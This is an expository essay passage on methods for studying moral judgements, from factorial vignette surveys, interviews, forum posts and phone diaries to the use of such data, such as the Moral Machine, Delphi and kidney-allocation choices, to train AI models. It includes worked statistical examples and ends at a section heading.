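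The same test works for percentages. Suppose a group splits evenly under one wording and its attitudes follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.22 would change the split to about 59 to 41, and an effect of 0.50 would change it to about 69 to 31. Either effect would create a majority. But if 95% of people condemned an act under one wording, an effect of 0.50 would still leave about 87% condemning it.

Comparisons between groups are usually more reliable than claims about what a group approves of. If a wording makes framing someone in the Magistrate case sound half a point better to everyone, it raises the American and Chinese averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison is misleading only if the wording affects the two groups differently, as a translation might.

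### Changing one detail at random

The best argument for vignette surveys is that they can show what *causes* verdicts to change. Suppose some people, chosen at random, read that the truth about the framing might come out, and the rest read that it certainly won't. If the two groups' average verdicts differ by too much to be chance, the change in the text must have caused the difference.

Comparing versions of a vignette can show what causes people's judgements even if individual answers are unstable, because random instability only makes the estimate less precise. Observing real cases works much less well. For example, real cover-ups that stay secret differ from exposed ones in many other ways, such as how competent the officials were, and researchers can't ask the public about a cover-up it has never heard of.

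To find the average effect of one detail in a factorial survey, researchers compare its two versions while holding the other details fixed, and then average over all the combinations of other details:

average effect of A = Σ *p*(*b*) × [mean verdict with A and *b* − mean verdict without A and *b*]

Here *b* is one combination of the other details, *p*(*b*) is the share of vignettes with that combination, and Σ means adding up the results for every combination. Political scientists call this the average marginal component effect.

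For an invented example, suppose that 400 people each read one of four versions of the Magistrate case, with 100 people per version. The versions vary whether the framing will stay secret and whether the riot would kill 10 people or 1,000. On a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 7 ("completely right"), the averages are:

| | Truth might come out | Certain to stay secret | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
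| Riot would kill 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Riot would kill 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Half of the vignettes mention 10 deaths and half mention 1,000, so the average effect of secrecy is (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 1.6) = 1.0 point. The average effect of raising the number of deaths from 10 to 1,000 is (0.5 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 2.2) = 1.6 points. If the standard deviation within each version is 1.5, the margin of error on each effect is about 0.3 points, so neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

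Secrecy has four times as much effect when 1,000 lives are at stake, and only the combination of secrecy and 1,000 deaths takes the average rating above the midpoint. When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. Secrecy adds one point on average, but that figure is not correct for either row.

The average also depends on which cases the researcher chose to write. If three quarters of the vignettes had mentioned 1,000 deaths, the effect of secrecy would have been (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.75 × 1.6) = 1.3 points, with no change in anyone's opinion. There is no correct mix of cases, so the average does not measure how much people care about secrecy in general.

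Randomisation also guarantees only that the change in the *text* caused the difference. Readers may have inferred something from the change that it wasn't meant to convey. For example, "Nobody will ever find out" might suggest that the officials are unusually competent, and so more likely to be right about the riot.

### What an average shift can hide

An average shift of one point can come about in different ways. Suppose that secrecy raises the average among 100 people from 3 to 4. All 100 may have moved up one point, or 25 may have moved up four points while the other 75 didn't move. The statement "People think that secrecy makes the framing less wrong" would be true of everyone in the first case but only a quarter of them in the second.

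Looking at all the ratings instead of just the average would sometimes help. If 25 people jump from 2 to 6, a cluster of sixes appears that wasn't there before. But different people read the two versions, so the researcher never sees anyone move, and even the complete set of ratings may fit more than one story. Suppose that half of the first group answers 2 and half answers 4, while half of the second group answers 3 and half answers 5. Either of these could explain the result:

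| | People who would rate the risky version 2 | People who would rate the risky version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds alike | Would rate the secret version 3 (+1) | Would rate it 5 (+1) |
| People respond in opposite ways | Would rate the secret version 5 (+3) | Would rate it 3 (−1) |

The average rises by one point in both rows, and the researcher collects the same ratings. But in the second row, half of the people think secrecy makes the framing *worse*, perhaps because nobody will ever clear the man's name. The researcher learns that the detail matters on average, but not that people disagree about which way it matters.

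The same problem arises in the debate about framing effects. In 2016, Demaree-Cotton used differences between groups to argue that framing leaves about 80% of people's moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals are susceptible. Suppose that 60% approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. If everyone who is influenced moves in the same direction, 20% of people are influenced. But if some move in the opposite direction, the share could be much larger. In the extreme case, everyone who approved under the first wording would disapprove under the second, and everyone who disapproved would approve, so the wording would change everybody's answer. The 80% figure is therefore the most that could be unaffected.

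To see whether wording changes an individual's judgement, researchers can show each person both versions of a vignette. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't establish how far framing undermines people's judgements, and they tested four kinds of framing on the same individuals. With this design, however, the first version may influence the answer to the second, and a respondent who sees that only one sentence has changed may guess what the researcher is looking for. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that even the ranking of two acts in sacrificial dilemmas can reverse, depending on how researchers ask for the judgements and whether people evaluate the acts separately or together.

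One pair of answers is also too little to establish what an individual thinks. In the British study, about half of the ratings changed by almost two points in a week, although only the characters' names were different. If Anna rates the risky framing 3 and the secret one 5 a week later, she may care about secrecy, or her rating may have changed regardless of the framing. A researcher would need her answers to many such pairs to tell. Even a reliable difference wouldn't reveal her principle, because her reason might be moral or prudential.

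### Votes on citizenship and replies to job applicants

Researchers can also test whether a detail that changes survey answers has the same effect on real decisions. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto published such a test in 2015. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Before each vote, voters received a short official description of the applicants. The researchers showed a sample of Swiss citizens descriptions of invented applicants, randomly varying characteristics such as country of origin. They then compared the effect of each characteristic on the survey answers with its effect in the referendums.

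The survey results matched the real votes closely. In the best version, where respondents saw two applicants side by side, the estimated effects were on average within about two percentage points of the actual ones.

In a 2024 study of hiring, Andrea Forster and Martin Neugebauer sent about 3,000 applications from invented people to employers in Germany who had advertised jobs, and recorded the replies. About eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical applicants in a factorial survey. The survey was much less successful here, as the effects of applicants' characteristics on the answers did not match their effects on real replies well. The mismatch remained after leaving out employers who seemed to give socially acceptable answers or make little effort.

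The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one survey succeeded and the other failed, but one possible explanation is that the Swiss vote was more like answering a survey than hiring is. A Swiss voter read a few facts about a stranger and answered yes or no in private, without giving anything up, almost exactly as a survey respondent does. An employer compares each applicant with all the others, has a limited number of interviews to offer, and may have colleagues who disagree. An applicant who seems acceptable on a questionnaire may therefore get no reply because better ones applied. By the time the survey arrives, the job may also be filled and the employer no longer under pressure to choose.

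Neither study measured moral verdicts. A Swiss voter could reject an applicant because of his nationality and admit that this was unfair. A survey that reproduced the voter's prejudice would predict the result better than one that recorded only her belief in fairness. Both studies also compared average effects, so even the Swiss survey's success doesn't show that it could have predicted how any particular person voted.

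The Swiss result is still encouraging for some third-party judgements. Suppose a town held a referendum on whether to dismiss officials who had framed an innocent man, and sent every household a one-page summary of the facts. A factorial survey might well predict which facts would lose the officials votes. Using the survey to predict what the officials would do would be much riskier because, like the employers, they would be under pressures that the text leaves out, such as a crowd outside, a police chief demanding an answer, and perhaps a suspect whose family they knew.

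## Interviews, real dilemmas and diaries as other ways to collect moral judgements

Researchers can interview people who have faced real dilemmas, read the dilemmas that people write up themselves, or send questions to people's phones during the day. Each method supplies something that a vignette survey lacks. For example, an official who had to decide with a crowd outside could describe pressures that a vignette leaves out. But all three methods make it harder to compare people or to find out what changed their verdicts.

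### Kohlberg scores the reasons

Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview uses imaginary cases, as a survey does, but it scores people's reasons rather than their verdicts. In one case, an interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal a drug for his dying wife, and then asks why. According to *Social Drinking, Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Denton, 1988), the test has three forms with three dilemmas each, and a scorer matches the person's reasons to one of five stages. Kohlberg's earlier scheme had six. People at Stage 2 understand fairness as tit for tat, while those at Stage 3 take the point of view of others in general and follow the Golden Rule.

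Suppose one person says Heinz should steal the drug because his wife would do the same for him, and another says he shouldn't because he wouldn't want anyone breaking into his own shop. A survey would record a yes and a no. Kohlberg's scorer would probably put the first answer at Stage 2 and the second at Stage 3, and the first would stay at Stage 2 even if the same tit-for-tat reasoning had led to a no.

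The interview therefore recovers the reasons behind a judgement, but the scorer has to rank them. Kohlberg claimed that each stage of moral development is more adequate than the ones before it. Nails reports in *Social-Scientific Sexism* that the philosopher Owen Flanagan criticised this claim. Ranking reasons means taking a side in ethics, and so does separating moral reasons from prudential ones.

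The people in an interview's story are still imaginary, and the respondent doesn't have to act. The evidence is mixed on whether her stage of moral reasoning predicts what she does. In 1973 Richard Krebs and Kohlberg interviewed 100 sixth-grade children and also gave them a chance to cheat on tests. Of those at Stage 5, 80% resisted, compared with 45% at Stage 4, 22% at Stage 3, 36% at Stage 2 and 19% at Stage 1. Children at the top of the scale resisted far more often than those at the bottom, but those at Stage 2 resisted more often than those at Stage 3.

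Denton interviewed 20 men and 20 women while they were out drinking and would soon have to decide whether to drive home. She measured how drunk they were with a breathalyser and interviewed them again later in an academic setting. She asked them about two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and about drinking and driving. They reasoned at lower stages in the bar, especially if they had drunk a lot. Practice may explain some of the later improvement, since the bar interview came first. Almost all of them said that people shouldn't drive after drinking, but every intoxicated participant except one drove home, whatever their stage of reasoning.

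Stages may still be related to behaviour, since, as with the mice, there was little variation in behaviour to predict. But the result does show that having a good reason may have little effect on what people do at closing time.

### Women deciding about a pregnancy

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, wanted to hear people reason about a choice they actually faced. In *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"* (2018), she recalls first planning to interview male students about the military draft. The draft ended in 1973, the same year the Supreme Court legalised abortion. Like a man facing the draft, a pregnant woman had to choose between two options within a limited time. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Supporting Women's Voices*, clinics in Boston's South End, university counselling centres and Planned Parenthood referred women to her.

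In a second retrospective with the same title, *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, Gilligan lists some of the questions. She asked each woman what choices she was considering, how she thought about each, and who was involved in the decision. She also asked whether there was a right way to make the decision, and if so, whether it was right just for her or for anyone. Gilligan could learn what each woman thought the problem was about because the woman described it herself, whereas a vignette fixes the options and the question in advance.

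*In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985) uses interviews to challenge Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Kohlberg had derived the stages from a study of boys and men, and women typically came out at Stage 3, where being good means pleasing and helping others. Gilligan thought the scale was at fault. The women's thinking also developed through three levels, from an egocentric view to a societal and then a universal one, but the development was in how they understood conflicts between themselves and other people.

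She found the same concern in interviews with women in and around a university. When she asked four of them very general questions about morality, each mentioned the wish not to hurt anyone. A 31-year-old said she would find it hard to steal a drug to save her own life, although she thought it would be right to steal one for someone else. The Heinz story couldn't have revealed this, because Heinz steals for his wife.

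These interviews supply what critics say surveys lack. The woman gives her reasons, will act on her answer, knows the people it affects, and has good reason to be serious. But other researchers have to trust the interviewer's reading of what she said. The Harvard Crimson reported that only a select few had seen the transcripts. Nails, who had seen some of them, found Gilligan's conclusions highly subjective and called the work literary criticism disguised as science. Gilligan replied that she gave access to researchers with a legitimate purpose, and that most of the studies based on the transcripts had confirmed her findings.

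She also says that the women "weren't a sample" and that the study was exploratory. This is a fair defence of the interviews, but it weakens any conclusion about women in general. The abortion interviews included no men, so they can't show whether the concern with hurting others comes from being a woman or from having to decide about a pregnancy. A man deciding whether to move his mother into a nursing home might express a similar concern.

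### Students who had faced a sit-in

Norma Haan compared how the same people reasoned about imaginary and real dilemmas. In 1964, months of argument over political activity at the University of California, Berkeley, ended in civil disobedience and mass arrests. Haan and her colleagues M. Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block studied students who had faced the choice of whether to take part. In a 1975 article, Haan reported that many of them reasoned at a different stage about the protest than about Kohlberg's imaginary dilemmas.

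If so, a score on the Heinz dilemma does not reliably predict how someone will think when the police are on their way. Like Denton's results, this counts against treating a stage as a fixed trait. It doesn't show which score is the better measure of a student's moral judgement.

Haan's design has an advantage over Gilligan's, because all the students were talking about the same event. But they were looking back on it, and had good reason to remember motives that justified what they had done, such as principles if they had gone to jail or doubts if they had gone home. Any link between high stages and joining the protest is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg distinguishes his highest stages partly by what people think about civil disobedience, so the scoring may favour protesters.

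An interview leaves a record that others can re-examine, as Candee and Kohlberg did with the Berkeley data almost twenty years later in *Moral judgment and moral action* (1987).

Interviews about the past can also reveal judgements that a two-option question can't record. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane quote a Dutch veteran whose compound couldn't hold all the refugees who came to it. He wheeled people who had passed out into the compound in a wheelbarrow, then went back for more, which few vignettes allow. "So yes, you always do the wrong thing," he said, thinking of everyone who didn't fit. If researchers had asked him whether he should have taken in one person or another, he might have chosen, and they would have recorded a preference but missed his belief that both choices were wrong.

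### Dilemmas people post online

Vignettes can describe situations most people will never face, such as running a refugee compound. To study the moral problems people do worry about, researchers have used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum. Users describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Strangers reply with a verdict and usually an explanation.

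In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments. They read several hundred posts to identify 29 kinds of dilemma, had participants label about 5,000 posts, and trained a computer program to label the rest. A post could belong to several kinds.

The most common kind, in 44% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Failing to do what the other person wants or expects appeared in 24%. One user had taken other people's clothes out of the washing machine and not hung them up. Another expected his girlfriend to lint-roll his jacket. More than 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend, whereas the standard trolley cases are about strangers. This figure slightly overstates how many posts are about what people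 in a relationship owe each other, because the program looked for words that name relationships, and a post can mention a mother without being about what the writer owes her.

Commenters were least severe about the second of these situations, in which the writer had failed to do what someone expected. On average, 24% of the verdicts on such a post were negative, compared with 31% for all posts and 45% for posts about cheating. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people worry more than they need to about saying no to others. Perhaps they do, but the commenters had heard only the writer's side of the story.

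The forum collects judgements from people who post their own dilemmas and from people who comment on them. Posters have acted, know the people involved, and care enough to ask. Commenters give reasons but are otherwise in much the same position as survey respondents, judging strangers from a few paragraphs with nothing at stake. They may also have read the other replies first, so a thousand matching verdicts are weaker evidence than a thousand matching survey answers given separately. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* uses the forum because thought experiments often lack the complexity of real life, and other researchers have used its posts to train language models.

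The forum leaves out many people. About 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. The posts are in English, and people in societies that put more weight on family duty may worry about different things. People who feel sure they were right also have no reason to post, including, for example, an official who framed an innocent man and had no doubts about it.

To check their results, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the country's population, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The kinds of dilemma that were common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73 across the 29 kinds), although accidental harm was now the most common. The forum's results are therefore unlikely to reflect only the habits of young Reddit users. But the researchers again asked for cases of doubt, so they couldn't include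 people who have none.

### Five prompts a day

Phone prompts reach people who would never write a post. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014) reports that they recruited participants through Craigslist, Twitter and other sources. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. If so, they described it in a few words and rated their emotions, their happiness and their sense of purpose.

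Psychologists call this method experience sampling, or ecological momentary assessment. Because participants report only on the last hour, they have less time to forget an event or embellish it. They also decide for themselves what counts as moral, whereas researchers decide this in a vignette survey.

The typical participant answered 80% of the prompts, giving 13,240 reports in all. People reported a moral or immoral event in 28.9% of them (15.3% moral and 13.6% immoral). Half of the events concerned care or harm, 14% fairness and 13% honesty. Loyalty accounted for less than 5%, which seems hard to reconcile with how often relationship problems come up on Reddit. Part of the explanation is that the two studies sorted events differently. Helping your sister could count as care in one and as a relationship obligation in the other. The settings also differed. Excluding events that people only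 heard about, 64% of the events in the phone study happened in public places and 23% at home. Someone may tell a researcher about a small event, such as a stranger holding a door, but wouldn't ask about it online.

People were about three times as likely to report doing something moral as doing something immoral, but more than twice as likely to hear about immoral acts as moral ones. Both figures may be partly accurate, since people gossip more about bad behaviour. But people are probably less ready to report their own lies than other people's, and the prompts record behaviour only through self-reports.

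Diaries make it hard to compare people's moral judgements, because no two people report the same event. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to know whether religious people's good deeds were better than other people's. They in effect turned the deeds into vignettes by giving the written descriptions to 249 outside judges, who rated the two groups' deeds as equally right.

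People who had done something moral were more likely than average to do something immoral later that day, which fits laboratory evidence that good deeds make people relax their standards. But the researchers could not assign good deeds at random, so something else about those days could explain the pattern.

Diaries are still useful for checking whether a survey result appears in ordinary life. In *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found that people wanted to punish a wrongdoer less the closer they were to him, and more the closer they were to the victim. The finding about closeness to the wrongdoer agrees with the judgements of the Chinese respondents who judged imaginary wrongs most mildly when their own parents committed them.

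### Yan's alternatives

Yan departs further from the questionnaire than most of these researchers, proposing Socratic cross-examination, qualitative interviews, and the study of literature and film.

A questioner cross-examining the student who marked a 6 for the framing would ask her to explain her rating, and might ask whether officials could frame her to stop a riot. If she changed her answer, both of them would learn something. Hansen and colleagues' Socratic questionnaires are a mild, scripted version of this. A freer conversation would test her commitment better, but it would go differently with every student, and a forceful questioner could talk some students out of views they really hold.

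Qualitative interviews let people describe moral problems in their own terms, as Gilligan's did. Researchers have also asked interviewees how they would decide who gets a donated kidney. Whether an interview captures what Yan cares about depends on its subject and on how the researcher analyses the transcript. If the researcher codes every answer into one of five categories and reports the percentages, much of what the person said is lost, as it is when survey answers are averaged.

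Literature and film supply the people and the history that short cases leave out, as Tolstoy does for Ivan Ilyich. A novel can also show someone failing for many years to live by what he says, which no experiment can do. But Tolstoy decided what would happen to Ivan, and a different author could have made a similar man die contentedly. A reader can learn from a novel what a moral judgement involves, but not how many people share it. To find out whether American and Chinese students disagree about the Magistrate case, a researcher would still have to ask them.

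### How the methods compare

The entries below describe typical uses. Researchers can improve some of them, for instance by asking survey respondents for their reasons, or by interviewing many people about the same real event, as Haan did.

| Method | Reasons | Action | Particular people | Seriousness | Cost | Comparability | Experimental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette survey | Only if researchers ask | None | Rarely | Unknown | Low | High | High |
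| Kohlberg's interview | Yes, and scored | None | Imaginary | Some, since people must explain themselves | High | Fairly high, but depends on the scorer | Some |
| Interview about a real decision | Yes | Yes, planned or remembered | Yes | Usually high | High | Low, unless all faced the same event | None |
| Forum posts | Yes, from writers and commenters | Writer's own account | Known to the writer, strangers to commenters | Likely in writers, uncertain in commenters | Low per post | Low between writers, higher between commenters on one post | None |
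| Phone prompts | Little beyond a short description | Participant's own account | Often | Real events, but hurried answers | Moderate | Low | None |
| Socratic cross-examination | Yes, and challenged | Only if it concerns the person's own life | Sometimes | Often higher than in a survey | High | Low | Little |
| Literature and film | Yes, the characters' | Yes, the characters' | Yes, usually invented | Depends on the work and the reader | Low | Same text, but readings differ | None |

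## Moral survey answers as training data for machines

Vignette surveys appeal to engineers who want machines to act on human values, because a computer can process thousands of ratings or choices much more easily than a few long interviews. Researchers use the term "value learning" for attempts to infer people's values from such data. Colleagues can challenge a psychologist's misreading of a survey in a journal, but a program that learns the same mistake from the data may go on to apply it to patients or pedestrians.

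### From a verdict to a prediction

Morlat and colleagues used answers to their survey to build a program that predicts moral judgements. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger near his barn; 59% of answers supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. These percentages fit 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17. That is about a sixth of the 101 participants, which is consistent with the researchers having spread the scenarios over six groups.

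The program compared this spread of answers with the spreads for other cases of the same act and grouped cases with similar spreads. A language model then listed features shared by the cases in a group, such as "late at night", and the program learned how strongly each feature pointed to each group. Given a new case, the program checks its features, picks the most likely group and predicts that group's most common answer. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the majority's answer.

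On average, the predictions matched the majority about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that the researchers asked directly. Random guessing among three answers would match it a third of the time. This scoring doesn't account for the three people who blamed the farmer. The program also groups cases by how people answered, so it can group together two shootings that people supported for quite different reasons.

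Companies use labels to train chatbots too. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare possible replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the company adjusts the chatbot to score well on that model. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes such training as presenting a system with "cases paired with judgments", so that it gives the judgement most closely analogous to those it has seen. But two cases can be analogous in one respect and different in another, and the label doesn't show which respect mattered.

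### The choice model

When respondents choose between two options, researchers often describe their choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(*w* · (*x*_A − *x*_B))

Here *x*_A is a list of numbers describing option A, such as how many decades of life a patient would gain from a transplant and how many children she has, and *x*_B describes option B in the same way. The list *w* gives each feature a weight. The model multiplies the difference in each feature by that feature's weight and adds up the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive total gives nearly 100%. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made.

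Suppose the weights are 0.8 for each decade gained and 0.5 for each child. Patient A would gain two decades and has no children, while patient B would gain one decade and has two children. The total is (0.8 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.2, so the model predicts that people will choose A 45% of the time. If neither patient had children, the total would be 0.8 and the model would predict that people choose A 69% of the time.

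The model can give weight only to features included in *x*. A respondent might care only about children, with a weight of 1 per child, while the survey records only the decades of life each patient would gain. If the patient who would gain one more decade always has one more child, she chooses that patient 73% of the time. The model then gives each decade a weight of 1, and its predictions match how often she chooses each patient. But if a childless patient would gain two decades more than a father of two, the model predicts that she will choose the childless patient 88% of the time, when she would do so only 12% of the time.

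A missing feature can also be unrelated to the others. Suppose another respondent gives each decade a weight of 1 but also cares about something unrecorded, which adds 2 to the total in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. When the patients differ by one decade, he chooses the one who would gain more in 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. The model's estimate of the weight of a decade is then only about 0.45, which makes his choices look careless even though he has a reason for each.

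### Two rules with the same labels

Even when the survey records every relevant feature, the labels may not show which one matters. Suppose researchers train a machine on variations of the Magistrate case, in which officials can stop a riot by punishing a man. Respondents choose between punishing him and letting him go. The man is guilty in some versions and innocent in others. Whenever he is innocent, the story also says that the truth will probably come out, because too many officials know it.

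Respondents punish the guilty man and release the innocent one. They might be following either the rule "Never punish the innocent" or the rule "Do not punish an innocent man, because it would be found out". The two rules give the same label in every training case but opposite answers when the punishment is certain to stay secret.

In the choice model, let stopping the riot have a weight of 3 in favour of punishment. For a guilty man, the predicted chance of punishment is then σ(3), or 95%. Innocence and likely discovery always occur together in the training cases, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If that sum is −6, all of these versions fit equally well:

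| Weight on innocence | Weight on discovery | Chance of punishing an innocent man if discovery is likely | Chance of punishing him if secrecy is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | −6 | 5% | 95% |
| −3 | −3 | 5% | 50% |

Another million labels of the same kind would not determine which row the machine learns. Many training methods favour one row because they penalise large weights, which tends to split the weight evenly between two features that always occur together. The machine would then be as likely to frame the man as to release him, though no respondent holds that view. A more complicated model can fit the training cases just as well, but the labels would leave the same choice open.

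Researchers could add cases in which secrecy is certain, as they would in a factorial survey. This works when they already know which two rules they want to tell apart. But a story with 20 details that can each be present or absent has more than a million versions, and nobody can collect labels for all of them. A single respondent's explanation, such as "because he didn't do it", would at least point to the first rule. People's stated reasons aren't always what produced their verdicts, but researchers can use even a doubtful reason to choose which case to try next.

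### The Moral Machine and the option to treat people equally

The best-known project of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018. Players decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone, choosing between its passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians. The researchers varied details such as the age, sex and social status of the people at risk, and collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that other researchers later used the data to train models that predict individual and group judgements.

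In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied that the game made people seem more willing to discriminate than they are, because players had to choose which group the car should spare. When they let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally, most wanted it to ignore sex, age and status.

A survey with no option to ignore age can misrepresent a player's view. Suppose a player thinks the car should ignore age but, when she has to pick somebody, spares the child over the adult 55% of the time. The choice model then gives being a child a weight of 0.2. If engineers program the car to take whichever option scores higher, and nothing else differs, it will always spare the child, even though the player didn't want age to count.

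Even a car that has to hit somebody could ignore age, for instance by braking in its own lane whoever is ahead. Whether this is the best policy is a moral question that players' answers can't settle, because players couldn't choose this policy in the game.

### Labels from forums and comics

Other datasets took their cases from everyday life. Scruples contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes with verdicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Its cases usually include the relationships between people that trolley problems leave out, but its labels come from commenters who read only the poster's account.

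Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues first presented in 2021, gives a moral judgement on almost any action a user describes. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* that Delphi's training data combined several collections of judgements about everyday conduct, much of it originally from online forums. They object that Delphi cannot identify the principle behind a judgement.

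In 2022, Zeerak Talat and colleagues made the broader criticism that moral judgement should not be automated in this way, partly because a record of some people's opinions starts to work as a recommendation once a machine presents it as the answer. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledge that it has limited cultural awareness and reproduces biases. This partly meets the criticism, because a survey can test the factual claim that most Americans would call an action rude. But when Delphi's output is "This is rude", that is a moral claim, and there is nobody to defend it.

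Al Nahian and colleagues tried to collect principles along with labels. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly, so the researchers could label each of the 1,387 short texts by checking which boy was in it. They then asked 150 paid workers to choose from a list of 27 principles the ones that some of the pictures illustrated. Three people judged each picture, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). People understood the principles differently, and one action could fit several.

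Because such scattered labels are hard to learn from, the researchers had a language model choose the principles instead. They asked it five times about each picture, kept its most frequent answers and had people review them. This should make the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that the workers were wrong to find several principles in one story. A boy who helps a classmate on crutches at the salad bar may be showing both kindness and respect.

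### Changing answers about kidneys

Kidney allocation is a more realistic subject than runaway trolleys, since hospitals often have one kidney and several patients who need it. In 2020 Freedman and colleagues used people's choices between imaginary patients to design a tie-breaking method for a kidney exchange. Later studies have examined whether such choices are good enough to use in designing these systems.

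*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies that put the same questions to the same people over two weeks. The second analysed answers from 52 people, who saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions. The descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and weight category. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

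Three of these pairs were easy, and people chose the same patient more than 99% of the time. In the three hard pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people answered consistently on all six pairs. The percentages slightly overstate consistency, because they measure how often each person chose whichever patient he or she picked more often. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%.

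Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In one hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. The researchers also estimated each person's weights with the choice model and found that answers changed more often when the two patients' total scores were close. The model predicts this, since a difference of zero means a 50% chance of choosing either patient. A person whose answers change may therefore hold a stable view that the two patients have equal claims. The paper raises this possibility, but points out that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to who gets the kidney.

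Close cases show much more than easy ones about how a particular person weighs one consideration against another, because nearly everyone agrees about the easy ones. But people change their answers to close cases, which is a problem for anyone using those answers to train a machine.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models trained on separate sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. So a good part of the disagreement may come from training each model on just 60 answers, rather than from people being inconsistent.

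The paper concludes that a single session can be enough when people's preferences are clear, or when 80 to 90% stability is acceptable. It recommends repeating the questions for policies about who gets a kidney.

### What the interviews revealed

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about the same kind of decision. They asked which facts about patients should count, then presented three pairs and discussed the participants' choices. Participants imagined that they were on a hospital committee designing the rules.

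Half of the participants used a feature in a way that a simple weight can't represent. Several thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether one child was affected or two. Suppose the choice model is fitted to such a person's choices between childless patients and parents of one child, and gives each child a weight of 1.5. It will predict that she favours a parent of two over a parent of one 82% of the time, even though she sees no difference between them.

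Other participants thought the importance of one feature depended on another. Two of them counted child dependents only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. A model that gives dependents the same weight whether the patient is 35 or 75 can't represent this, though a researcher who knew about the connection could add it.

People also counted the same feature for different reasons. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered, but some took it as a sign of medical urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first. These reasons usually favour the same patient, but they conflict when one patient has waited eight years in fairly good health and another joined the list last month and will soon die. One participant who valued waiting time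 said that in such a case the urgent patient "has to trump" the other.

Participants also differed in why they considered drinking and smoking. Some used these habits to predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney, while others held patients responsible for having damaged the old one. Both groups might choose a light drinker over a heavy drinker in every survey question, and so produce identical labels. But they could disagree about a man who drank heavily for years and has now been sober for ten. The first group would have little reason to give him lower priority, while the second might still think he should wait.

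The interviews also recorded doubts and feelings that a choice alone doesn't show. Four participants changed an opinion during the conversation, and six were unsure of a judgement. One chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another liked the idea of leaving the decision to a computer, because he would then "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". He trusted the machine to be fair. But on Gaita's view, regret is part of understanding what the decision means for the patient who doesn't get the kidney, so a committee that felt none would lose part of that understanding. Most participants wanted a person to oversee the machine or to make the final decision.

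The study had only 20 participants, so it can't show how common any of these ways of thinking is, and it relies on their own accounts of how they decided. But even one person who considers only whether someone has dependents, not how many, shows that a single weight per child can't describe everyone.

### Better models of how people choose

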